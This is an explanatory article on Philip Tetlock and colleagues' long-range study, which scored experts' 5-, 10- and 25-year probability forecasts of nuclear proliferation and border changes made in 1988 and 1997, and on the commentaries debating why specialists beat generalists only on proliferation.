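# Tetlock's 25-year test of expert forecasts on slowly changing world politics

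## What did the study test, and how?

In 1988, and again in 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other highly educated people how likely it was that particular states would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether particular borders would change. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate the forecasts were. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other participants on nuclear questions at every horizon, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage on border questions.

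### The earlier project and its reputation

The questions began as a sideline to a much larger project, Expert Political Judgment, which Tetlock ran for about twenty years from 1984 and described in a 2005 book of the same name. He recruited some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists and asked them whether inflation would rise, who would win elections and where wars would break out. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the total at about 28,000 predictions, while Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361. The two counts are probably compatible, because participants typically gave a separate probability for each of three possible futures per question.

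Most of the forecasts that Tetlock could score for the book looked one to five years ahead. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events to which they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. Forecasting in their own field didn't help them much. When Tetlock described the project to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in 1988, Kahneman said the average expert would have trouble outdoing an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock called that more or less an accurate summary of the data.

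Tetlock's data do not support doubting experts in general, but the finding became famous as a joke about a dart-throwing chimpanzee and was exaggerated as people repeated it. Journal of Accountancy told its readers that the experts had done no better than monkeys with darts. Michael Gove, a British politician campaigning to leave the European Union, cited the project as a reason to doubt experts in general. As Tetlock and Gardner point out in *Superforecasting* (2015), the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all, and experts found it easiest to beat chance when they looked only a year ahead. The average also hides a difference between two groups of experts. One did worse than chance, while the other beat it and sometimes beat the extrapolation rule as well. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), noted that Tetlock had screened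 out questions that experts would find dumb. The test therefore included very few matters on which a field had reached firm agreement, and its results describe expert judgement on disputed ones.

When the 2005 book came out, only a few of the project's ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of its 25-year ones. Tetlock and colleagues now say the project presented no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile. A second misreading is that the project showed it to be futile, and Tetlock had some part in spreading this. In a *Foreign Policy* article excerpted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), he and Michael Horowitz wrote that most experts do only marginally better than chance at five years, and invited readers to imagine how much worse they would do at 15 or 20.

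Even within five years, accuracy declined less than is commonly believed. Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, went back to the book's figures and found smaller differences than he had expected. The scores in the notes published with the review imply that experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on forecasts of one or two years and about 16 points on forecasts of mostly three to five years. The share of the variation in outcomes that experts predicted fell from roughly 16% to 13%. Non-experts' probabilities were, if anything, a little closer to the actual frequencies at the longer range.

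Muehlhauser mainly wanted to know how well forecasts of ten years or more had fared, but he concluded that he could learn very little from the historical record. Many old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which can't be scored without knowing what counted as reliable. Forecasters seldom attached probabilities, so a person who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or wildly overconfident. There was rarely a simple method to compare the forecasts with, so it was hard to tell difficult forecasts from easy ones. A new study of old forecasts that Muehlhauser commissioned also had problems. Its assessors marked a 1975 forecast about the deep-space antennas of 1985 as wrong by 13 years, on the grounds that the antennas had already been in place in 1972.

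Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's projects came closest to usable evidence, and noted that most of the 25-year forecasts would resolve by 2022. In March 2023 he added a pointer to the finished study. He is also more directly connected with the study, since Open Philanthropy helped pay for the analysis, and Tetlock and colleagues thank him for prodding without which they might never have written the article.

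### Sceptics, Meliorists and the choice of questions

Tetlock and colleagues set up the test as a contest between two deliberately simplified camps. One camp, the sceptics, thinks long-range political forecasting is futile. Sceptics argue that tiny accidents can push history onto a different course, and that observers cannot measure the world finely enough to see them coming. They also think nobody can tell, after such an accident, whether events will return to the old path or move further from it. They therefore attribute apparent foresight to luck. Collins (2016) notes in *Why prediction is pointless* that Tetlock traced this position in his book to two sources, the nature of the world and human psychology.

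Tetlock and Gardner's favourite illustration is Mohamed Bouazizi, the Tunisian street vendor who triggered the Arab Spring when he set himself on fire in December 2010. In any year for decades beforehand, an observer could have listed Tunisia's poverty, repression and unemployed young people, but would have had no particular reason to pick 2010 as the year of an uprising.

Meliorists accept all this about Bouazizi but reject the general rule. They argue that some political arrangements absorb disturbances and stay as they were, so people with the right knowledge should be able to forecast some subjects far ahead in some periods. Tetlock and colleagues compare the task to that of a structural engineer, who cannot say when a house will slide down a hill but can use the slope, soil, foundations and storms to estimate how fast the risk builds. They therefore scored *cumulative-risk forecasts*,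 which give the probability that an event happens at least once before a given date. A forecaster who rated Tunisia a bad long-term risk would have earned credit on such a question without knowing the year or anything about Bouazizi.

The choice of questions could have decided the result in advance. Nobody can predict who will be the American president in 25 years, so the Sceptics would have won a test made up of such questions. Questions could also be too easy. It took no special insight to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to build a nuclear bomb. Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions between these extremes, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone". They settled on *slow-motion variables*, which are outcomes that rarely change, and chose ones that changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Nuclear status and national borders both qualified. Their stated aim was only to find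 any subject on which long-range forecasters had a reasonable chance of success. It is still disputed whether the questions were too easy, and in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues concede that this may partly explain the high scores.

The design was somewhat unsystematic. Few people in the original project expected forecasters to show any skill 25 years out, so Tetlock asked these questions only when an opportunity arose and never made them part of the main plan.

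### Questions and participants

For the nuclear questions, participants judged how likely each listed state was to "officially declare itself in possession of nuclear weapons" and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion, so a secret arsenal did not count. India and Israel needed special wording in 1988 because they already had the capability. For India, which had tested a device in 1974, the question was whether it would turn that capability into an open deterrent with further tests. For Israel, the question was whether the government would give up its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it had the bomb.

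Tetlock asked the border questions only in 1997. Some were about secession, which required a movement to win control of territory and recognition from at least one other state. Others were about changes to boundaries between states, whether by force or negotiation, which also required recognition from at least one other state. When scoring the answers, the researchers also counted changes that an army had imposed and most governments did not recognise. The 1997 participants also estimated the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The 100-year forecasts run until 2097. The study contains no forecasts about artificial intelligence.

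Tetlock limited the list to states with an active weapons programme, such as North Korea and Iran; states that had abandoned one, such as South Africa and Sweden; and states with an obvious capacity to build a bomb. He added one entry for terrorists and other non-state groups. Had he included all 200 or so states, the *base rate* (the share of cases in which the event happened) would have dropped close to zero, and participants would have spent their time ruling out unlikely candidates such as Fiji. There were 21 cases in each year, which makes 42 proliferation questions. Three of the countries went on to test nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because they appeared on both lists, giving five events in 42 questions, or 12%.

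The 40 border questions covered disputes and secessionist movements that an attentive news reader could see at the time or plausibly imagine, in places such as Ethiopia and Eritrea, China and Taiwan, Sudan, and Canada. Nine of them (23%) ended in change, including those on Russia's borders with Georgia and Ukraine and on the secession from Sudan.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues say that they used only exercises with at least 25 forecasters, but the 1988 group meets that threshold only if it is pooled with the 1997 group. To count as proliferation specialists in 1988, participants had to agree that a good portion of their careers had involved nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation, and four did. In 1997 participants rated themselves on a five-point scale and were asked to choose the top two points only if they had written articles or other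 analysis on the topic. This produced 11 proliferation specialists and nine border specialists, and the same person could be both.

Everyone else counts as a *generalist*, but only on the subject in question. For example, a proliferation specialist who had never worked on borders was a generalist on the border questions. The generalists of 1988 and 1997 were highly educated, but nobody had picked them for their forecasting records. They were therefore different from superforecasters, the 2% or so of volunteers with outstanding records in the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock's team entered from 2011, where most forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

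Participants answered on an 11-point scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The scale was poorly suited to rare events, and some participants complained. The researchers told them to answer zero whenever a probability felt closer to zero than to 0.1, so someone who put a risk at 4% wrote 0. A zero in these data should therefore be read as "less than about 5%" rather than "impossible", and 65% of all answers were zeros.

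The researchers also reminded participants that cumulative risk can never fall as the period lengthens, but let them decide how fast it should rise. If the risk in each period is a constant *f*, and what happens in one period does not affect the next, the chance of at least one event in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 10% risk per five years becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Few participants can have calculated this for each case. Most finished the proliferation set, which had 21 cases at three horizons each, in about an hour, or roughly one probability a minute. The border questions took slightly longer. Tetlock promised participants anonymity to spare them professional embarrassment.

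### Scoring the answers

The main measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Because the gap is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe, rather than a more cautious or more extreme one.

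Tetlock and colleagues also report a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident misses far more heavily. A forecast of zero probability for an event that then happened would receive an infinite penalty. Because so many of the zeros came from rounding, the researchers replaced them with 0.01.

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a benchmark. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, but when events are rare, almost anyone can beat that by giving low probabilities. The study therefore uses two tougher benchmarks. The *no-change benchmark* gives every event a probability of zero. It scores 0 whenever nothing happens and 1 whenever something does, so its average equals the base rate, which is 5/42, or 0.12, for proliferation over 25 years. The *base-rate benchmark* gives every case the true base rate. On the same questions, it scores about 0.014 for each of the 37 non-events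 and about 0.78 for each of the five events, for an average of 0.10. On borders over 25 years, the no-change benchmark scores 0.23 and the base-rate benchmark scores 0.17.

The base-rate benchmark uses information that nobody could have had in 1988 or 1997, and Tetlock and colleagues regard beating it as a real achievement. But it assigns Sweden the same probability as Pakistan, so a forecaster who knew roughly which countries were more dangerous could beat it without any idea of the overall rate. The generalists are a more demanding comparison for judging whether expertise helped, because they also knew roughly which countries were more dangerous.

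## How accurate were the forecasts after 5, 10 and 25 years?

On nuclear proliferation, specialists scored better than generalists at every horizon, and at 25 years their average Brier score was half that of the base-rate benchmark. On borders, the two groups scored the same. Both also beat the benchmarks, but by 25 years they were only slightly ahead of the base-rate benchmark.

| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Specialists | Generalists | Base-rate benchmark | No-change benchmark |
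|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

At five years, the generalists' forecasts on proliferation were slightly less accurate than a no-change benchmark that gave every state a probability of zero. Only one of the 42 questions had ended in a nuclear test by then, the 1997 question about Pakistan, so the benchmark was wrong just once. Generalists gave Pakistan only a 38% chance on average, and they also gave small probabilities to many states that did not test. Specialists gave Pakistan 58% and roughly tied with the benchmark. By ten years, four questions had ended in a test, which made the benchmark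 much less accurate. Two of those were the 1988 questions about India and Pakistan, which both tested in 1998, the last year of the ten-year period.

Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists and generalists across all 126 combinations of proliferation question and horizon. The specialists' average lead was 0.4 of a standard deviation of the differences. A lead this large would rarely arise by chance in 126 independent comparisons (p < 0.001), but these were not independent. Pakistan alone supplies six of them, so the test understates the uncertainty. On border questions, the generalists had a very slight lead that could easily be due to chance.

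The result for borders at 25 years also depends on the scoring rule. On the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident misses more heavily, both groups scored 0.51. That is only slightly better than the base-rate benchmark, which uses nothing but the true rate of change and would have scored about 0.53. The researchers replaced answers of zero with 0.01, but anyone who had answered zero for a border that then changed still took a penalty of 4.6 on that question. On proliferation at 25 years, specialists scored 0.17 and generalists 0.26, both clearly better than the benchmark's roughly 0.37.

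### The forecasts behind the scores

The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries explain most of the difference on proliferation. These averages combine the answers from 1988 and 1997, except for India, which was only on the 1988 list. At most four specialists judged India.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | First test after the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | 1998 |
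| North Korea | 72% | 52% | 2006 |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | 1998 |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | None by 2022 |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | None by 2022 |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | None by 2022 |

Generalists and specialists picked out the same five dangerous countries. Generalists gave each about an even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, while specialists gave the three that later acquired them more than 70% and Iraq well below 50%.

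Iran was the specialists' largest error. The averages and spreads in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* imply that Iran accounted for about a third of their total 25-year penalty, and Iran and Iraq together for about half. The specialists made few serious mistakes on the other states that never tested. They gave Taiwan 1%, Egypt 4%, South Korea 5%, and Saudi Arabia and Germany 6% each. Generalists gave higher figures for all of these except Germany, which they put at 5%.

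The specialists' advantage therefore lay in sorting the cases. Both groups were about equally good at matching their probabilities to how often events happened. Tetlock and colleagues show this by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + *b*(1 − *b*) − resolution

Calibration error is the average squared gap between a stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. The middle term, where *b* is the base rate, is the base-rate benchmark's score. Resolution is higher when a forecaster separates cases with very different rates of occurrence. Across the three horizons, calibration error on proliferation was tiny for both groups, at 0.002 for specialists and 0.003 for generalists. Resolution was 0.046 for specialists and 0.023 for generalists. On borders, calibration error was 0.002 for both groups, and generalists had slightly better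 resolution (0.038 against 0.033).

Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that made their field important. Both groups overestimated the risk of proliferation at 25 years, but specialists did so by less, an average of 4 percentage points compared with 6 for generalists. Of the specialists' 66 proliferation forecasts above 50%, 15 (23%) were for events that did not happen, compared with 37 of the generalists' 83 (45%).

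The study calls these percentages false-positive rates, but that term usually means the share of *non-events* that a forecaster rated more likely than not. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, takes the generalists' "high false‐positive rate" as a sign that they overestimated how easy it is to build a bomb. But the two groups' rates were almost identical under the usual definition. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, as the researchers did, specialists put 15 of 789 forecasts about non-events above 50%, and generalists put 37 of 1,683, which is about 2% for each group.

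The groups differed much more in how often they predicted events that did happen. Specialists gave a probability above 50% in 51 of their 69 forecasts about such events (74%), compared with 46 of 111 for generalists (41%). A higher share of generalists' alarms were wrong mainly because they raised so few correct ones. Poast is still partly right, since generalists gave non-events an average probability of 13% at 25 years and specialists gave them 9%, but most of that difference came from forecasts of 50% or less. A wrong alarm is also not necessarily a mistake, because someone who gives ten events an 80% chance should expect two of them not to happen.

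*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that a government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year probability reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms on 4% of non-events. There was only one event at that horizon, so the 82% means that nine of the eleven specialists in 1997 gave Pakistan a probability of at least 30%.

The main problem with the border forecasts was missed changes. Over 25 years, specialists gave changes that occurred an average probability of 37%, and generalists gave them 41%. Both groups gave 14% to changes that did not occur, so they could tell risky borders from safe ones. But across the three horizons, only about a third of their forecasts for changes that occurred were above 50%. False alarms made up 24% of the specialists' forecasts above 50% and 27% of the generalists', close to the figure for proliferation specialists.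 For changes that occurred within five years, border specialists gave an average probability of 28%, compared with 37% for generalists.

### Did accuracy fall with time?

Raw Brier scores worsened on both topics as the forecast horizon lengthened. In the researchers' regressions, the average score rose by 0.002 for each additional year on proliferation and by 0.005 on borders.

Part of that rise would have happened even if the forecasters' skill had stayed the same, because more events occur in 25 years than in five. As the base rate moves from near zero towards 50%, *b*(1 − *b*) grows, and it becomes harder to score well on the questions. For proliferation, the base-rate benchmark rose from 0.02 to 0.10, more steeply than either group's score. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) gives an extreme example in which a biased model for predicting osteoporosis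 scores 0.064 and a perfect model for a different outcome scores 0.168.

Raw scores can also make long-range forecasts look more accurate than short-range ones. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website for hobby forecasters. The average Brier score was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, probably because people had asked easier questions about the distant future. That explanation doesn't apply to Tetlock's study, because his participants judged the same cases at all three horizons, but the number of events still changed from one horizon to the next.

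One remedy is to measure each score against its own base-rate benchmark. On proliferation, the specialists' score was about two-thirds below the benchmark at ten years and half below it at 25, while the generalists' score went from about a third below to a fifth below. On borders, both groups were about a third below the benchmark at five and ten years, but less than a sixth below it at 25. Measured this way, accuracy fell between ten and 25 years, most sharply on borders, rather than declining steadily from the start. These comparisons are rough, however. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) warns that dividing by the benchmark also rescales the differences due to skill, and that there is no fair way to compare scores between sets of events with different frequencies.

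*AUC*, the area under the curve, avoids this difficulty because a higher base rate does not by itself change it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists' AUC on proliferation fell from 0.98 for five-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, while generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Even the generalists' 25-year forecasts on proliferation therefore ranked cases better than anyone's five-year forecasts on borders.

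AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a forecaster could halve every probability and keep the same AUC. The five-year figures for proliferation rest entirely on where participants placed Pakistan in 1997, so they are too weak a baseline to establish that the specialists' accuracy hardly declined. The 25-year figure of 0.97 is based on more evidence, but still only five events in three countries.

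Five of the 40 borders had changed by the tenth year, and nine by the 25th. The generalists' average probability for changes that occurred was 46% at ten years but 41% at 25, even though nobody's forecast for a given border was supposed to fall as the period lengthened. So generalists cannot have given the four later changes much more than 35% on average. These changes included South Sudan's independence in 2011 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Participants had been better at recognising disputes that were already close to a crisis in 1997.

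Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the Brier scores and extended it to 50 and 100 years. The curve implies that shortly after 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% to every question, while proliferation specialists would still do much better than that after a century. This extrapolation deserves little weight because it is based on only three horizons and on raw scores, which rise partly because events accumulate. The curve also climbs towards 1, the score for being certain and wrong about everything. A forecaster who knows nothing can always score 0.25 by answering 50% every time, and even that score is easy to beat when events are rare.

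### How forecasters adjusted for longer periods

Participants had to decide for themselves how much to raise their probability estimates for longer periods. If the risk is a constant 10% per five years, the compounding formula gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Someone who added the risks would say 50%, and someone who ignored the longer period would still say 10%.

The researchers used each participant's five-year answer to calculate what compounding and adding would give for 10 and 25 years, then measured how far the participant's actual answers were from each. If someone answered 20%, 50% and 80% for the three periods, for example, compounding from 20% would give 36% and 67%. That person's answers would be off by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Across all participants, the average gap was 8 points for compounding and 10 for adding. Participants followed the compounding formula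 only loosely, but they did raise their forecasts for longer periods, by an average of 4 points between five and ten years and another 8 between ten and 25.

Forecasters who began at 10% or more usually raised their forecasts too little. Proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to move away from their first answer, and that more logical forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The evidence for a link with expertise is weak. The average gap was slightly smaller on proliferation than on borders, but in the regression it did not differ reliably between specialists and generalists (p = 0.31).

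Rounding small risks down to zero also made some sensible answers look illogical. A five-year risk of 4% compounds to 8% over ten years and 18% over 25, so a participant who estimated the five-year risk at 4% would have been right to round these figures to 0%, 10% and 20%. The test compounded the rounded 0%, which gives zero at every horizon, and therefore counted the 10% and 20% as errors.

Raising a forecast by less than the formula requires can also be reasonable, because the formula assumes that the forecaster knows the risk. Suppose someone thinks a country is equally likely to have a 20% risk every five years or no risk at all. The five-year forecast is 10%, but the correct 25-year forecast is half of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 34%, rather than 41%, because early years without an event are evidence that the country was safe all along. The researchers considered a different defence, that the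 real risk may rise or fall over time, and rejected it for 1997 to 2022, but being unsure of the risk is a reason to stay below the formula even if the risk never changes.

### Averaging the forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues then tested whether groups did better than individuals. For each topic and horizon, they drew 500 random groups of a given size, combined each group's forecasts and scored the result. Larger groups did better, with diminishing returns, and the combined forecasts beat those of most group members. The gains were largest at 25 years.

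MacKay explains that the average of several forecasts always gets a Brier score at least as good as the forecasters' average score. The gain equals the variance of their forecasts, so averaging helps most when forecasters disagree most. Generalists gave Pakistan an average of 51% over 25 years, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Their individual scores on that question averaged about 0.31, while the averaged forecast scores 0.24. Averaging helped most at 25 years because disagreement was widest there. The combined forecasts also beat most of the individuals, which is more impressive because arithmetic doesn't guarantee it, and they did so by larger margins as the horizon lengthened.

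The researchers also tried a more complex method, the Regularized Bayesian Aggregator, which starts from a base rate and measures how far each forecast departs from it. If forecasters seem to hold different information, the method combines it into a forecast that can be better informed than any single person's. With enough forecasters, this method was the most accurate at five and ten years. But the researchers gave it the true base rates, which no real user would have had in 1988 or 1997. Even with them, it was slightly less accurate than the simple average at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialised knowledge still mattered at the shorter horizons, and that by 25 years forecasts differed mostly because of random error, which a simple average removes well.

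## Was the specialists' success skill, easy questions or luck?

In commentaries published with the study, the political scientists Daniel Treisman, Etel Solingen and Paul Poast each offered a reason why specialist knowledge helped people forecast nuclear proliferation but not border changes. Their explanations depend on a real difference between the topics, but the evidence for that difference comes from only three countries. If two of those countries' governments had chosen differently, the specialists' 25-year lead would have almost disappeared.

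### Why expertise helped on only one topic

Treisman's answer is causal regularity, meaning how consistently the same causes produce the same outcome. Specialists have an advantage only when regularity is moderate, because anyone can forecast very regular outcomes and nobody can forecast very irregular ones. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* summarizes his argument that proliferation falls in this middle range because a state has to meet a few well-defined conditions before it can become a nuclear power. Borders change for reasons that vary from case to case, so someone who has spent a career studying Quebec's separatists has learned little about the border between Congo and Rwanda.

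Regularity can even make distant forecasts easier than near ones. Treisman found that higher income goes with a move to democracy over 10 to 20 years, but not necessarily over shorter periods. This is because the change needs a trigger, such as an economic crisis, a military defeat or a new leader. Meliorists think about Tunisia in much the same way.

This explanation is weakened by the fact that Treisman judged the regularity of the two topics after the results were known. To avoid this problem, Tetlock and colleagues propose a test in which newcomers get a checklist of questions, such as whether a state has the means to build a bomb and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. If Treisman is right, the checklist should help a lot with proliferation and much less with borders.

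Poast attributes the difference to technical knowledge. Newspaper readers who follow Iran's nuclear programme will miss or misread important signs of its progress, but they can understand a border clash fairly well, and they have read about more border clashes than nuclear programmes. This could explain why generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists to most of the states that never tested a bomb, but not why they gave lower ones to the three that did. Technical difficulty was also not the main uncertainty about India, which had already exploded a device in 1974.

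Solingen suspected that generalists were reasoning like neorealists, who explain what states do mainly by their need for security. Neorealists argue that no world government protects states, so each must be able to defend itself and will eventually doubt its allies and want its own bomb. By that logic there should now be far more than nine nuclear states, perhaps the 25 or more that President Kennedy projected in 1963. Solingen thought specialists also understood what holds governments back, including domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military force.

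Tetlock and colleagues checked this against eight states that a neorealist would expect to want nuclear weapons, among them Japan, South Korea, Egypt and Iran. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists to six of the eight, which the researchers count as support for Solingen. But generalists were higher almost everywhere, exceeding the specialists by about 4 percentage points both on these eight states and on the 12 remaining entries, which included Brazil and Sweden. A neorealist should also have been especially worried about India, Pakistan and North Korea, but generalists were less worried about them than specialists were. This pattern looks more like greater uncertainty about which states to worry about than like neorealism.

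Tetlock and colleagues quote one forecaster's notes from 1997 that fit Solingen's account of the specialists better. "Many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them," the forecaster wrote. The forecaster made exceptions for South Asia and North Korea, judging nationalism there too strong for sanctions to work, and thought North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb. North Korea tested one nine years later. The researchers think most specialists reasoned this way, but they infer this from the pattern of the forecasts, and they chose the quotation knowing how things had turned out.

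### Forecasts with conditions attached

Poast also doubts that researchers should score yes-or-no forecasts. He argues that a good theory predicts what will happen *if* something else does. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to violence on a scale not seen since 1945, but he wrote in his first footnote that his argument assumed NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the western and central European powers have not fought each other since. The prediction looks like a failure if that assumption is ignored, but Poast concludes that it was quite accurate.

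That is too generous, because events never tested the prediction. A forecaster who attached an unlikely condition to every prediction would hardly ever be wrong. Poast is right, though, that a single probability can hide much of the reasoning behind it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people who in 1997 both gave North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other thought it had a 90% chance of surviving and, if it did, a 20% chance of getting the bomb. Both would get the same Brier score, although the first understood the weapons programme and the second understood the regime.

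In their reply, the researchers accept that a government would learn more from forecasts of how sanctions or a military threat would change Iran's chances than from a single figure of 30%. Some later work asks for conditional forecasts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the risk that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert thought this risk would rise by half if Iran acquired nuclear weapons by 2030, but nobody will be able to check that estimate if Iran doesn't acquire them by then.

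### Were the questions too easy?

Tetlock and colleagues call their questions a deliberately biased sample, so we can learn little from the scores about how predictable world politics is in general. They also concede that if every proliferation question had been as hard as the one about Iran, specialist knowledge would have been almost useless.

Easy questions cannot by themselves explain why specialists beat generalists, since both groups answered the same ones, and when a question is easy enough, everyone gets it right. Tetlock and colleagues report that the specialists' lead also held without the easy cases, although a Sceptic could argue that it came from dismissing states like Brazil and Sweden a little more firmly. The lead remained when they kept only the three states that went on to test nuclear weapons, when they added Iran, and when they added other states that monitoring agencies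 were watching in 1997, such as Iraq and Libya.

The narrowest version is a poor test because it selects cases by their outcome. If the event happened in every case, whoever gives higher probabilities scores better, and someone who predicted a bomb in every country would get a perfect score. The five countries that both groups rated most dangerous are a fairer test. The averages and spreads in the researchers' reply imply that at 25 years specialists scored about 0.20 on these five and generalists about 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% every time. So the specialists did better on the hard cases too, though about two-fifths of their total lead came from the easy ones.

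### Three countries

The small number of events is a more serious problem. The 126 overlapping scores in the significance test come from only 23 different entries. Ten of the scores are for events that happened, and all ten belong to India, Pakistan and North Korea. Even these three may not be independent, since Pakistan's tests followed India's within weeks. Judging from the study's design, there are too few events to rule out luck, though this doesn't show that the specialists were lucky.

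The choice of topic also makes luck a possible explanation. The researchers say in their reply that anyone who compares specialists with generalists on enough subjects will find some on which the specialists win by chance.

To check whether luck explained the specialists' lead, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. In one scenario, Iran had become a nuclear state between 2008 and 2022. The lead grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 of a standard deviation, because specialists had thought this a little more likely than generalists had. In another, Iran's bomb set off an arms race that spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya. Both groups' scores became much worse, and the lead shrank to 0.36. Specialists lose more from such surprises. They had given Saudi Arabia only a 6% chance of going nuclear within 25 years, compared with the generalists' 14%.

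The researchers concluded that these results weaken the objection that the specialists benefited from a fluke of history. In a later, more pessimistic reply, they warned that the specialists' edge "would vanish fast" if a nuclear Iran triggered a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond, but they gave no new figures. The two statements could both be true if the chain reaction reached more states than the original scenario included.

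Both scenarios add nuclear states, but removing some would shrink the specialists' lead more. If India and Pakistan had not tested, and everything else had stayed the same, the country averages imply that specialists would have scored about 0.082 at 25 years and generalists about 0.086. The actual scores were 0.050 and 0.083, so the lead would have nearly disappeared. How much this matters depends on how close the two governments came to not testing. In 2022 Tetlock's team informally asked colleagues about a dozen alternatives, including ones in which India, Pakistan or North Korea never declared itself a nuclear power. Only a nuclear Iran struck them as even moderately plausible. But people who already know what happened may find it hard to take the alternatives seriously.

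The result for borders was more robust. Specialists still had no advantage when the researchers assumed that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away, or when they reversed disputed rulings about Ethiopia's border with Eritrea and China's border with India.

### How one nuclear war would have reversed the ranking

The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, meaning the use of even one nuclear weapon in combat, depend even more heavily on a single outcome.

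| Average probability of nuclear war | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| Within 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| Within 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| Within 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war happened by 2022, so specialists scored better, as did participants who thought nuclear deterrence was robust. But when the only outcome is "no", a lower probability always earns a better score, whether it came from knowledge or complacency. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years.

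Tetlock and colleagues worked out what a war would have done to the scores, averaged over the 10- and 25-year forecasts.

| | Brier: specialists | Brier: generalists | Log: specialists | Log: generalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

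Specialists would have scored worse than the other group in either case. The later war would lower both groups' scores less because their ten-year forecasts would still have been right. As the researchers point out, it follows logically that when the best forecasters have dismissed a danger more firmly than everyone else, their scores fall the most if it happens.

The researchers had hoped to use people's records up to 2022 to decide whose forecasts for 2047 and 2097 to trust. Those records don't help, because the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years. The 50-year figures are averages, although Williams and colleagues later listed them as medians. Individual answers varied widely.

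### Why catastrophes may need a different score

Brier scores barely distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, almost the same, although the second person thought the event a hundred times less likely. The logarithmic score is −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave the event, so their penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues prefer logarithmic scoring for dangers whose worst cases are vastly worse than the typical one, and Brier scoring for more routine events.

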